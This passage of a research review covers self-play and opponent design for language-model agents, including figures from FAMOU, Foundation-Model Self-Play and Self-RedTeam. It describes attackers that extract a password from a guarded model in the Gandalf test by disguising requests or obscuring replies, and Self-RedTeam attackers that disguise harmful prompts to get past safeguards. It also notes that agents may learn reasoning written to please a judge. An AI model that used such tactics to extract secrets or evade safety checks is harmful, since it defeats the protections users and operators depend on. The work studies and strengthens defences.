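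The language model receives the current program, the rules and the results against each opponent, and returns a complete new version. Whenever a version becomes champion, it joins the pool of opponents that later versions have to beat. The system then finds the opponent against which the champion has its lowest win rate and doubles that opponent's weight, w. It multiplies all the other weights by (1 − 2w)/(1 − w) so that the total stays at 1. With five equally weighted opponents, the hardest one's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.15 each. If the same opponent is still the hardest next time, its weight rises to 0.8 and the others fall to 0.05 each. A third doubling would take it above 1, so the rule needs a cap.

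Candidates play only three games against each opponent in the first screening. In early tests, those scores barely correlated (0.11) with the results of 20 to 40 games, so FAMOU also runs 20 games per opponent before it confirms a champion.

Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two other systems that evolve code, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, neither of which adds champions to its opponent pool. Each system ran three times with each of two language models, for 400 iterations per run. The final programs played five opponents from training and five that none of the systems had played before. The table shows the share of games they won; some of the figures for training opponents are calculated from the published overall averages.

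| System | Language model | Training opponents | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against the training opponents but far worse against unseen ones, as one would expect if it had fitted its programs to a fixed pool. FAMOU's lead against unseen opponents was 27.5 points, or about five standard errors, judging by the spread between runs. With Gemini, its lead was 19.5 points, or about two standard errors.

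The three systems differ in other ways, and FAMOU played more games because Li and colleagues gave each system the same number of iterations rather than the same computing time. They therefore removed FAMOU's features one at a time, using Gemini. The score below is 70 per cent win rate and 30 per cent winning margin.

| Version | Score | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FAMOU | 0.521 | | |
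| Champions don't join the pool | 0.450 | −0.071 | 0.084 |
| No 20-game evaluation | 0.385 | −0.136 | 0.002 |
| Equal weights for all opponents | 0.424 | −0.097 | 0.160 |
| None of the three features | 0.432 | −0.089 | 0.020 |

All the changes are in the expected direction, but Li and colleagues ran each reduced version only once and call the results suggestive. In the main experiment, the score of the full system with Gemini had a standard deviation of 0.108 between runs, so two runs of the same system would typically differ by about as much as these versions do. The p-values don't account for this variation, because they come from comparing win rates across the ten opponents within single runs. For two of the three features, removing that feature alone also hurt performance more than removing all three, which is hard to explain except by chance or complicated interactions.

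The comparison with the other systems is good evidence that FAMOU as a whole produces more general programs, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from past champions or from giving extra weight to the hardest opponents.

### Reading a summary of past strategies

Both of these systems mostly keep past opponents out of the prompt. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes them. Its agents write strategies in prose for 13 games and negotiations, and the language model behind the agents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the matches by following those strategies. In each of four rounds, a language model summarises all the opponent's strategies so far, and the agent writes a response to the summary. At the end, the model combines the agent's own strategies into a final one in the same way.

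Shen and colleagues compared the version with summaries to one that responds only to the opponent's latest strategy. They measured strength as each version's average payoff in a tournament against nine methods' strategies, excluding games against itself. To measure robustness, they froze each strategy, let an attacker revise its own strategy over ten rounds, and took the frozen strategy's lowest payoff. The version with summaries scored higher on both strength (0.533 against 0.491) and robustness (0.421 against 0.374). It was stronger in 10 of the 13 scenarios.

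The largest exception was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the version without summaries scored 0.899 for strength and the version with them scored 0.500. Without summaries, agents looked only at the latest strategy and soon settled on defecting, which is always the best reply in a single round. The summaries included earlier strategies, which probably slowed the move to defection. Excluding this game would raise the average lead in strength of the version with summaries from 0.042 to 0.078.

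The comparison changes more than what the agent reads about its opponent. The shorter version drops the summarising step, which in the full version also produces the agent's final strategy. Some of the gain may therefore come from combining the agent's own strategies. Fictitious play gives a reason to expect this, because a player's average strategy is safer than its latest response.

### What a long history costs

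Prompt space is the most obvious limit on showing past opponents to a language model. Ten Core War programs total at most 1,000 instructions, while ten of FAMOU's programs total 5,000 to 17,000 lines. A learner's own record also grows quickly. In one setting of *S3Gym* (2026), which tests whether models can improve at games by judging their own play, the prompt contains every step the model has kept from earlier episodes. If the prompt is too long, the software cuts off the end of that record and keeps the current episode in full. If the record is chronological, this removes the most recent of the earlier episodes, which are probably the most useful.

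Sparring partners take time, though they use no prompt space. One full test of a FAMOU program requires 200 games and takes about ten hours, or about three minutes a game. At that rate, each champion in the pool adds about nine minutes to the first screening of every candidate, unless the games run in parallel. Rho and colleagues run 4,096 simulations at once and would run out of graphics memory if each had its own opponent, so they divide the simulations into ten groups with one opponent each. The learner therefore meets at most ten past selves at a time, however many are stored.

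Old opponents may also stop being informative, because games that every candidate wins cannot show which candidate is better. If all opponents have equal weight, keeping old ones also reduces the influence of new ones, so the newest in a pool of 100 counts for only 1 per cent of the score. One response is to train against a chosen subset of past policies instead of all of them, as *InnateCoder* (2025) does with a method called Local Learner.

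Another option is to favour recent opponents, as Rho and colleagues do. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) treats equal weights and weights that fade with age as two settings of the same formula. But favouring the newest opponent can bring back the cycle. Suppose the newest opponent always throws rock and has a weight of 0.6, while the older ones are split evenly between the three throws. The older opponents cancel out, so paper scores 0.6, rock 0 and scissors −0.6. The learner picks paper, as it would if it had seen only the newest opponent, and would do so even if the extra weight were much smaller. Rho and colleagues' robots face a less extreme version of this problem, because their networks change gradually and one policy can do well against several opponents.

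FAMOU's rule weights opponents by difficulty instead of age, so an old opponent can regain its importance if the learner forgets how to beat it. But the rule can also give the hardest opponent too much weight. After two doublings in the example above, the other four opponents together make up only a fifth of the score, so a candidate could raise its score by beating the hardest opponent while getting worse against the rest.

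That would resemble the overfitting in Kumar and colleagues' single-opponent runs. Hennes and colleagues' filter similarly sometimes left only one opponent in the prompt. Designers can check for this overfitting with little extra compute by occasionally playing the newest program against every stored opponent, including those with little weight or left out of the prompt, and giving more weight to any that have started to win again.

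## How does what agents see affect the variety of strategies they find?

A language model that sees other programs can copy them or avoid repeating them. Self-play systems that show a model its own side's earlier programs and ask for something different find more varied strategies than systems that show it the current opponent and ask for a program that wins. But those systems differ in several ways at once, so nobody yet knows how much of the variety comes from what the model sees.

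### Copying, countering and avoiding

A model that reads a stronger rival's program can gain a lot by adopting it. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) encourages this in its tournaments of board and card games. After each round, every agent receives all its rivals' code and the full match logs, and has to fix weaknesses in its own program and adopt better approaches from others. If all the agents adopted the leader's approach, only one strategy would be left.

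Models also imitate examples in less direct ways. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) gave the small model OLMo-7B five examples before each writing task. It reports that examples from the most original tenth of a collection made the model's writing more original on two datasets, with a weaker effect on a third. Similarly, conventional programs in a prompt may lead a model to write more conventional programs.

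When code is visible, strategies can also converge for reasons other than copying. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), programs can read each other's code during play. Over ten rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents settled on strategies that worked. But the agents were also learning from results, and simple strategies often do well in this game, so copying may have contributed little.

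A model can also use an opponent's code to write a counter that works only against that opponent. A series of these counters may look varied because each has a different target, or it may cycle through the same few strategies. In an asymmetric game such as Car Tag, a pursuer can't simply copy an evader, because the two move differently. The opponent's code is therefore mainly useful for writing counters, though the model can still copy earlier programs from its own side.

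A model can also learn from those earlier programs what to avoid. *EvoPINN* (2026), which searches for better ways to train neural networks on physics equations, gives its model a record of past attempts so that it doesn't repeat known failures. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model sets reasoning tasks and learns to solve them. Removing earlier tasks from the prompt for writing new ones lowered performance, possibly because the new tasks became less varied, though the drop is only indirect evidence of that.

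### A model that sees only its last program

Hiding other programs from a model prevents it from copying them, but it may still repeat itself. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) had language models rewrite short programs that steer an agent around a grid. At each of 300 steps, the model saw only the latest program and the permitted commands. Its new version replaced the old one whether or not it was better, so there was no pressure to converge on a good strategy.

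To compare the programs' structures, Gurkan and colleagues reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps the loops and conditions but replaces details such as "turn left" with placeholders. In 87 per cent of the chains, more than 93 per cent of the 300 rewrites produced a skeleton that had already appeared. Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs. A standard method that replaces a random part of the program with random code showed no comparable convergence.

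The model couldn't see the programs it had already written, so showing them to it might help. Gurkan and colleagues didn't test that. They also studied only the programs' text, so some programs with the same skeleton may have behaved quite differently.

### How to measure variety

The simplest measures compare text. BLEU, for instance, scores the overlap between short sequences of words. Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from a text. Texts with similar content usually get similar numbers. Researchers can also compare behaviour, by checking what two programs do in the same situations or how they perform against the same opponents.

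These measures can disagree. Suppose three rock-paper-scissors programs respond to the opponent's last throw, with rock numbered 0, paper 1 and scissors 2. "Mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3.

| Program | After rock | After paper | After scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three written rules, one for each throw | Paper | Scissors | Rock |
| B: (last throw + 1) mod 3 | Paper | Scissors | Rock |
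| C: (last throw + 2) mod 3 | Scissors | Rock | Paper |

A and B share almost no text but always make the same throw. B and C differ by one character, yet B plays whatever beats the last throw and C plays whatever loses to it. A text-based measure would rate B and C as near-duplicates and A as different from both.

In Foundation-Model Self-Play, Dharna and colleagues use a map that combines variety with strength. They represent each program by an embedding of 64 numbers and reduce these to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the programs differ most. They then divide the resulting plane into 625 cells. Coverage is the number of cells that contain at least one program. The quality-diversity score also takes account of how well the programs play:

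QD-score = (1/625) Σ (win rate of the best program in each cell),

where empty cells count as zero. A method that fills 100 cells with programs that win 80 per cent of their games scores 0.128. One that fills 200 cells with programs that win half their games scores 0.16, so a method can come out ahead with weaker programs if it finds enough different kinds.

The map is based on each program's text, including its name and description. One evader in the paper is described as using "Q-learning to adaptively learn the optimal evasion strategy". Q-learning uses rewards to learn which action works best in each situation. But this program's reward is minus its distance to the pursuer, so it learns to move closer. It still counts towards coverage on the map as a Q-learning evader, and the mistake would show only in its win rate.

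### The four versions of Foundation-Model Self-Play

Dharna and colleagues compare four versions of their system:

| Version | What the model sees | What it has to write | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | One previous policy | A new policy | One policy per side |
| Vanilla | Both sides' current policies and their score | A policy that does better against the current opponent | One policy per side |
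| Novelty-search | A randomly chosen policy from each side, their score, and earlier policies similar to the one from its own side | A policy unlike those shown | Every policy judged to be new |
| Quality-diversity | The same as novelty-search | The same as novelty-search | New policies, and the better of two similar ones |

In the last two versions, the system finds the stored policies whose embeddings are closest to the new one and has the language model judge whether the new policy is really different. If it isn't, the novelty-search version discards it, while the quality-diversity version keeps either the new policy or its nearest neighbour, whichever does better against the other side.

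In Car Tag, each version had three runs, and GPT-4o wrote 250 policies for each side in each run. A policy's score was its average over 100 games. Each game began from random starting positions and gave the pursuer 1,000 steps to catch the evader. Dharna and colleagues then compared the versions by testing each one's policies against a shared pool that included human-written policies and a sample from every experiment.

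The two versions designed to produce different policies covered more of the map than the other two (p = 0.0042 for pursuers and 0.0067 for evaders). Their programs included simple rules, search algorithms and filters that estimate where the opponent will go next. The quality-diversity version had the highest average QD-score, but its lead was statistically significant only for evaders (p = 0.0195), not for pursuers (p > 0.5).

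The extra variety didn't clearly produce a better champion. The vanilla version found the highest-rated evader, and even the open-loop version found a strong pursuer. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned many pursuit algorithms from textbooks and public code.

The comparison between the open-loop and vanilla versions comes closest to testing the value of seeing the opponent and the score. Their coverage didn't differ significantly, but with only three runs of each, no difference could have been significant. The Mann-Whitney test compares how the runs rank, and even if every run of one version had higher coverage than every run of the other, the two-sided p-value would be 0.1.

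Dharna and colleagues also tried changing the starting programs at random, without a language model. This filled one cell after 250 iterations, and four for pursuers and two for evaders after 100,000. These results seem to contradict Gurkan and colleagues, who found random changes more varied than a language model's. However, the two studies changed programs in different ways and measured variety differently. Changing a number or an operator barely alters a program's embedding, while replacing a whole branch often creates a new skeleton. How inventive or repetitive language models appear therefore depends partly on the measure used.

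### A game where feedback mattered more

The second game, Gandalf, is a safety test in which an attacker has one message to get a secret password out of a guarded language model, GPT-4o-mini. The attacker is a program that writes the message and looks for the password in the reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 300 attackers per run, with four runs of each version. Each attacker played ten rounds against every level. The table shows the median win rates of the attackers each version found.

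| Level and guard | Quality-diversity | Novelty-search | Vanilla | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2: a weak instruction to keep the secret | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3: text filter on the reply | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 4: second model checks the reply | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 5: keyword filter on the message | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
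| 6: second model checks the message | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 7: all four checks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The open-loop version, which had no feedback, won 15 per cent of the time at levels 3 and 4 and never from level 5 on. The vanilla version won at least 60 per cent of the time at every level from 3 to 6. Both keep only one policy, so the difference probably comes from the feedback and the instruction to improve. However, their coverage of the map again didn't differ significantly, so these changes didn't clearly make the attackers more varied.

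As in Car Tag, the two versions that included a request for different policies had higher coverage than the other two (p = 0.0080). The quality-diversity version also had the highest QD-score (p = 0.0286). This is the lowest p-value the test can give when comparing four runs with four others, and any overlap between the two groups would have raised it above 0.05.

No attacker beat level 7. Some got past the checks on the message by disguising their request, but the checks on the reply usually stopped them. Others got past the checks on the reply by making the password harder to recognise, but the checks on the message caught them. The model would have had to see an example of each approach to combine them, which Dharna and colleagues point out was unlikely because the prompt contained similar policies. Seeing similar policies may help a model avoid repeating them, but it needs to see dissimilar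 ones to combine different ideas.

Feedback mattered much less for defence. When the models wrote new guards, all four versions, including open-loop, stopped 18 strong attackers within a few iterations. The guards also had to answer six harmless questions, so they couldn't win by refusing everything.

### Separating information from instructions

These results don't isolate the effect of information, because the versions also differ in their goals and in which policies they keep. The rule for keeping policies also affects later prompts, since a system that stores varied policies has more varied examples to include in them.

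In Car Tag, the prompt that asks for variety also lists ideas, such as moving at a tangent to the attacker or using the opponent's past moves, and encourages the model to explore new algorithms. The prompt that asks for improvement does neither. Some of the extra variety in Car Tag could therefore come from these suggestions. They can't explain the result in Gandalf, where both prompts contain the same list of ideas.

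A better experiment would vary only the programs in the prompt. One group would see the opponent's code, another its own side's earlier policies, a third both and a fourth neither. The groups would use the same model, write the same number of programs and face the same opponents. Running each group once with an instruction to win and once with an instruction to be different would separate the effect of information from that of the goal.

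Experimenters should draw the example programs from a collection fixed in advance. Otherwise, a group that writes varied programs would also see more varied examples later. Groups that see fewer programs should receive unrelated code to make their prompts equally long, because a long prompt may itself change what a model writes.

Rahmani and colleagues gave the target's code to only some challengers, which comes close to isolating the effect of seeing an opponent's code. But the code came with advice to avoid fragile exploits, which the other challengers never saw. Giving every group the same advice would remove this difference.

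The fixed collection would also allow a direct test of copying. For each prompt, the experimenters could choose at random which stored programs to show and which to withhold, then compare the new program with both sets. If new programs are on average closer to the programs shown than to those withheld, the model is copying; if they are further away, it is avoiding them. The comparison should include behaviour against outside opponents, since a copy with new variable names could be mistaken for an original program if only the text were compared.

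Four runs per group would be too few, because a difference between two groups would be significant only if every run in one scored higher than every run in the other. The experiment would also need several games, because feedback had very different effects in Car Tag and Gandalf.

### Questions that only look different

Apparent variety is also misleading in systems where one model sets questions for another. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) study this problem in R-Zero, where a Challenger writes maths questions and a Solver answers them. The Solver answers each question several times. If s is the share of its attempts that give the most common answer, the Challenger's reward for difficulty is min(s, 1 − s), which is highest when s is one half.

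R-Zero penalizes the Challenger for repetition, based on how many questions in the current batch have similar wording. The Challenger can avoid this by returning to questions from earlier rounds or by rephrasing the same one. Three of the questions in the paper are slightly different wordings of the same problem, counting the ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. Another common method is to change the story. Counting chickens and rabbits by heads and legs requires the same equations as counting motorcycles and cars by vehicles and wheels.

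R-Diverse compares each new question with all the valid questions from earlier rounds. A language model first translates the question into a short Python program, without comments or meaningful variable names, and the system then compares the embeddings of these programs. The chickens and the motorcycles should produce almost the same code. The extra penalty is

P = 0.5 × max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, a − 0.25),

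where m is the similarity to the closest past question and a is the average similarity to all of them. With m = 0.8 and a = 0.35, the penalty is 0.20, a large deduction when the reward for difficulty can't exceed 0.5. The Solver also practises on old questions, which make up 30 per cent of its training data.

The same translation step could improve the Car Tag map, where names and descriptions affect a policy's position. But someone would still have to watch the Q-learning evader play to discover that it learns to approach its pursuer.

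Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each question repeated one of the three closest questions from earlier rounds. They also tested the Solvers on seven sets of maths problems, averaging the accuracy over the seven:

| Measure | R-Zero | R-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions, from first to last measurement | 71% to 84% | 59% to 53% |
| 4-billion-parameter Solver after three rounds | 49.1% | 50.7% |
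| 4-billion-parameter Solver after five rounds | 42.9% | 52.6% |
| 8-billion-parameter Solver after three rounds | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| 8-billion-parameter Solver after five rounds | 53.1% | 56.5% |

The repetition rates are high partly because GPT-4o was instructed to count a shared mathematical technique as repetition, and to do the same with doubtful cases. The difference between the two systems is more informative, but the test may favour R-Diverse. The three closest past questions were selected using the same embeddings that R-Diverse's penalty uses, so the judge could miss some repeats if the Challenger learned to write questions with unusual embeddings. Choosing the past questions by another method would test for this.

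The accuracy results suggest that the changes helped, at least for the smaller model, which was almost ten points ahead of R-Zero's smaller model after five rounds. Removing both the memory penalty and the practice on old questions lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1. Li and colleagues don't report variation between runs, so these smaller differences could be noise. On one of the seven tests, the R-Diverse Solver's accuracy rose from 2.2 per cent after the second round to 16.0 after the fourth, which by itself raises the average by two points.

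R-Diverse changes the Challenger's reward but keeps the prompt used in R-Zero. That prompt contains no past questions, so the Challenger learns to avoid repeating them only through training. Training also affected variety in Self-RedTeam, where Liu and colleagues found that attackers used a wider range of tactics when they trained alongside a defender than when they trained alone.

GPT-4o's weights stay fixed in Car Tag, so it can't learn from a reward in this way. To avoid repetition, the system has to either show the model earlier policies or reject near-duplicates after the model writes them. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) rejects them by comparing embeddings. Rejecting near-duplicates keeps them out of the population without giving the model anything to copy, but the model may waste many attempts on programs it has already written.

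## Who should see an agent's reasoning?

A language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts. A designer can show that text to the opponent, to the judge that assigns rewards, or to the training algorithm. Experiments show that reasoning changes how agents play, but these experiments compare private reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't show whether hiding the reasoning helps. A designer can also give hidden information to the training algorithm alone, which can speed up learning without revealing anything to either player.

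### Three readers

An opponent that reads an agent's reasoning during a match may learn what the agent is about to do. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) analysed 250 repeated games against five opponents. When the opponent followed a simple rule, such as always cooperating or always defecting, the model used about 31 per cent of its reasoning to identify that rule. It settled on a belief early and acted on it. When several rules fitted the moves so far, its belief was noisy and poorly predicted its action. Reasoning may therefore reveal the most in simple games, where the opponent could often predict the action without reading it.

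A judge that reads an agent's reasoning can reward how the agent chose its action as well as the action itself. For example, it could give less credit to an agent that refuses a dangerous request only because of one alarming word. But the agent may then learn to write reasoning that scores well and has little to do with how it chose.

The training algorithm affects the reasoning even if nobody reads it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, train a language model to play both sides of negotiation and word games. For each turn, the update follows the direction

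(R − b) ∇ log π(y | o),

where R is the player's result, b is a running average of results for that role, o is what the player observes, and y is everything it writes, including its reasoning. If the result is better than average, the update makes all of y more likely. Training can therefore reinforce a line of reasoning that had nothing to do with the win, although such accidents should mostly cancel out over many games.

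### How Self-RedTeam assigns rewards

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, and neither role sees the other's reasoning. The attacker receives a harmful or benign request and rewrites it, trying to disguise harmful requests and make benign ones look suspicious. The benign requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues use 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged.

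The judge is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. It sees only the final text from each role. The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth one point, the defender scores as follows:

| Prompt | Response | Harm | Refusal | Total |
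|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite score. With these values, it can get a positive score only with a harmful prompt, so it has an incentive to turn benign requests into harmful ones. An extra reward for prompts that get the same harmfulness label as the original request discourages this. Both roles also earn a reward for separating their reasoning from their answer in the required format. This is the only reward that depends directly on the reasoning, and the content of the reasoning doesn't affect it.

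Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium. An unsafe response scores −1 and a refusal scores 0. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would always score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. The proof doesn't rely on private reasoning and would also work if the defender could read the attacker's thoughts. It doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

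In practice, training made the models safer, but not fully safe. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful responses to 74.2 per cent of the disguised harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak test set. Training it only as a defender, against a fixed set of prompts, reduced this to 50.5 per cent, and self-play reduced it to 37.2 per cent. Both trained versions also had supervised training on ordinary requests to preserve their general usefulness. Self-play produced 50 per cent more training examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

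### More tactics against a defender that adapts

Self-play also produced more varied attacks. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each of about 250 attacks per method to one of 35 tactics. They then calculated the effective number of tactics, 2^H, where

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and p is the share of attacks that use each tactic. An attacker that uses four tactics equally often has an effective number of 4, and one that always uses the same tactic has an effective number of 1.

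The self-play attacker scored 4.6, while an attacker trained against a fixed defender scored 1.9. The attacker trained against a fixed defender placed the request in a detailed story or setting 86.3 per cent of the time, whereas the self-play attacker's most common tactic, playing down the request, made up 29.8 per cent of its attacks.

The self-play attacker had also received the supervised training, but this explains little of the difference. Without that training, the self-play attacker's published entropy of 2.08 gives an effective number of 4.2. The gap was smaller for benign requests alone, at about 4.9 to 3.3. These comparisons change the attacker's opponent, so they show the value of a defender that adapts, but they don't test whether the attacker's reasoning should be private.

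A separate comparison suggests that reasoning itself makes attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues removed reasoning from self-play, the attacks were less varied than those of either of the other two attackers, measured by word overlap and by text embeddings.

### Self-play with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues also conclude that hidden reasoning reduces unnecessary refusals. They report that after self-play without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 52.8 per cent of harmless prompts that look suspicious, compared with 93.6 per cent with their full method. However, the full method also adds supervised training. Adding only reasoning raised the figure to 85.2 per cent.

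The table below uses adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak to compare versions that differ only in whether the model reasons. The last column shows how much reasoning changed the gap between the share of benign prompts answered and the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response. A positive number means the model became better at telling benign prompts from harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful responses, without and with reasoning | Benign prompts answered, without and with reasoning | Change in gap, in points |
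|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6%, 51.0% | 89.2%, 94.8% | −13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3%, 31.8% | 95.2%, 94.0% | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.8%, 27.2% | 94.8%, 95.5% | +4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4%, 14.0% | 52.8%, 85.2% | +20.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original safety training removed | 6.2%, 53.6% | 47.0%, 91.8% | −2.6 |

With reasoning, both Llama models answered many more benign prompts but also gave more harmful responses. For the standard Llama model, the benefit outweighed the harm, while the version without its original safety training mostly just refused less often. The gap between the rates of benign prompts answered and harmful responses given widened for three of the five models and narrowed for two, with an average change of +2.6 points.

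Some of these changes may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues used their full method to train eight versions of the Llama model without its original safety training. Across these versions, the standard deviation was 7.1 points for the share of benign prompts answered and 8.1 points for the share of harmful responses. If the Qwen models vary by a similar amount, changes of 4.3 points are weak evidence of a real effect.

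Reasoning also lowered all five models' scores outside the game, on AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate fell from 37.7 to 21.0 per cent, and adding the supervised training brought it back to 38.1.

None of these results measures the effect of secrecy, because removing the reasoning takes away the model's chance to plan as well as any text its opponent might have read.

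### Testing whether secrecy helps

A proper test needs three groups: one without reasoning, one with private reasoning and one whose opponent can read the reasoning. Comparing the first two shows the effect of private reasoning, and comparing the last two shows the effect of hiding that reasoning from the opponent. Self-RedTeam has only the first two groups.

In Self-RedTeam, each game is a single exchange in which the attacker moves first. The defender could read the attacker's reasoning before responding, but the attacker has already sent its prompt by the time the defender reasons. For the attacker to use the defender's reasoning, the experimenter would have to allow several exchanges per game or show the attacker the defender's reasoning from earlier games.

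Revealing the attacker's reasoning could also make the defender's task too easy. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the attacker describes the original request in its reasoning as exploiting vulnerable people, then plans how to get past the model's safeguards. A defender that saw this could refuse without examining the prompt. It might do very well in training and then fail with real users, whose requests don't come with such reasoning. All three groups should therefore face the same outside attacks at the end, with no access to the attackers' reasoning.

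The reasoning can also mislead a reader about what the attacker will do. In another example, a Llama attacker used its reasoning to look for ways to justify manipulating social media, but then refused to write the attack in its final answer. Llama-3.1-8B refused 25.3 per cent of the time when playing the attacker, while the Qwen attackers refused less than 0.11 per cent of the time. Refusals would therefore interfere less with a test that used a Qwen model.

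In a fourth group, the defender could see reasoning from an unrelated attack, to control for prompt length. Either all the groups should have the supervised training or none should.

The main experiment would take only four to eight days on one four-GPU machine. Each run of Self-RedTeam takes two to four hours on such a machine, and the experiment would need 48 runs, 16 for each of three groups. With a standard deviation of 7 points between runs, 16 runs per group would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

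### Inferring what the opponent keeps private

An agent that can't read its opponent's reasoning can try to infer the reasons for the opponent's moves. *EpiAgent* (2026) trains a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to do this while playing both sides of two games.

In the first game, a buyer and a seller have up to ten turns to agree on a price. The second game is five rounds of Kuhn poker, in which each player holds one card from a three-card deck. Each player also has a private persona that stays the same throughout the match. A negotiator might be patient or in a hurry, and a poker player might bluff too much or fold too easily.

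Before each move, the model writes a guess, ẑ, about its opponent's private information. It then chooses an action based on its guess, its own private information z and the history h. Training runs for about 120 iterations, switching between improving the guesses and improving the actions every ten.

The training data doesn't need to include the opponent's true persona, because the system scores a guess by how well it predicts what happens next:

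r = log p(o′ | h, a, z, ẑ),

where a is the player's action and o′ is its next observation. The same language model estimates this probability, and the system adjusts the score for the length of the observation. Suppose a poker player bets and the opponent folds. If the guess "folds too easily" gave folding a probability of 0.8, it earns log 0.8, or −0.22. If "calls too often" gave it a probability of 0.1, that guess earns −2.30.

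In EpiAgent, the reward depends on a part of the agent's reasoning that the opponent never sees. The agent can't raise its reward with a guess that merely sounds sensible, because the guess has to predict the opponent's behaviour. However, the model that makes these predictions also plays the opponent during self-play, so its predictions may be less accurate for other opponents.

The experimenters tested whether training the guesses helped by comparing EpiAgent with a version that also wrote guesses but was trained only on its actions. The scores below are averages over five opponents. The agent played as the seller in bargaining and moved first in poker. A bargaining score of 1 means the player got its target price, and 0 means it got its minimum acceptable terms or made no deal. In poker, a player scores 1 for finishing with more chips and −1 for fewer. A player loses 3 points for an invalid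 move in either game.

| Game | Guesses trained | Guesses not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.321 | 0.204 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.091 | 0.031 |

In bargaining, the version with trained guesses did better against all five opponents. The poker result is weaker, because 60 per cent of the lead came from games against EpiAgent itself. Poker scores also depended heavily on the training schedule. Against one fixed opponent, EpiAgent scored 0.181 when training switched every ten iterations, but only about 0.04 when it switched every five or fifteen. That difference is more than twice the average gain from training the guesses, so confirming the poker result will take more training runs.

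EpiAgent also beat an agent trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but without a separate guessing stage. In matches without invalid moves, EpiAgent averaged 0.092 as the buyer in bargaining, compared with 0.041 for the other agent, and 0.042 when moving second in poker, compared with −0.026. The comparison excludes matches with invalid moves because agents without reinforcement learning made such moves in 23 to 55 per cent of poker matches, which inflated EpiAgent's lead over them.

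### What if the agent knew the persona?

*EpiAgent* also includes a test close to one-sided disclosure. The trained model played with a random guess about its opponent's persona, its own guess, or the true persona. The last column shows the model's gain over random guesses when it used its own guesses, as a share of its gain when it knew the true persona.

| Game and role | Random | Own guess | True persona | Share of benefit |
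|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, buyer | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 | 80% |
| Bargaining, seller | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 | 23% |
| Poker, moving second | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 | 72% |
| Poker, moving first | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 | 78% |

In three of the four cases, the model got at least 70 per cent of the benefit without being told the persona. Telling it the persona added 0.02 to 0.08 to its score. The two poker gains from disclosure are smaller than the standard deviations reported for the same pairings, so they could be due to chance. All of these matches were against the fixed opponent that the experimenters used to choose the training schedule, which may somewhat inflate the scores with the model's own guesses.

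A persona also reveals much less than a full record of reasoning. It describes a general style, while a poker player's reasoning would probably include its card and its next move. If an agent benefited from seeing that reasoning, it would be hard to tell how much of the benefit came from knowing the opponent's strategy and how much from knowing its card.

### A value estimate that sees both sides

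A designer can let the training algorithm use hidden information while keeping it from the player. Many reinforcement learning methods train a value estimate, V, alongside the policy. It predicts the player's future score from the current position. After each action, the algorithm compares what happened with that prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ).

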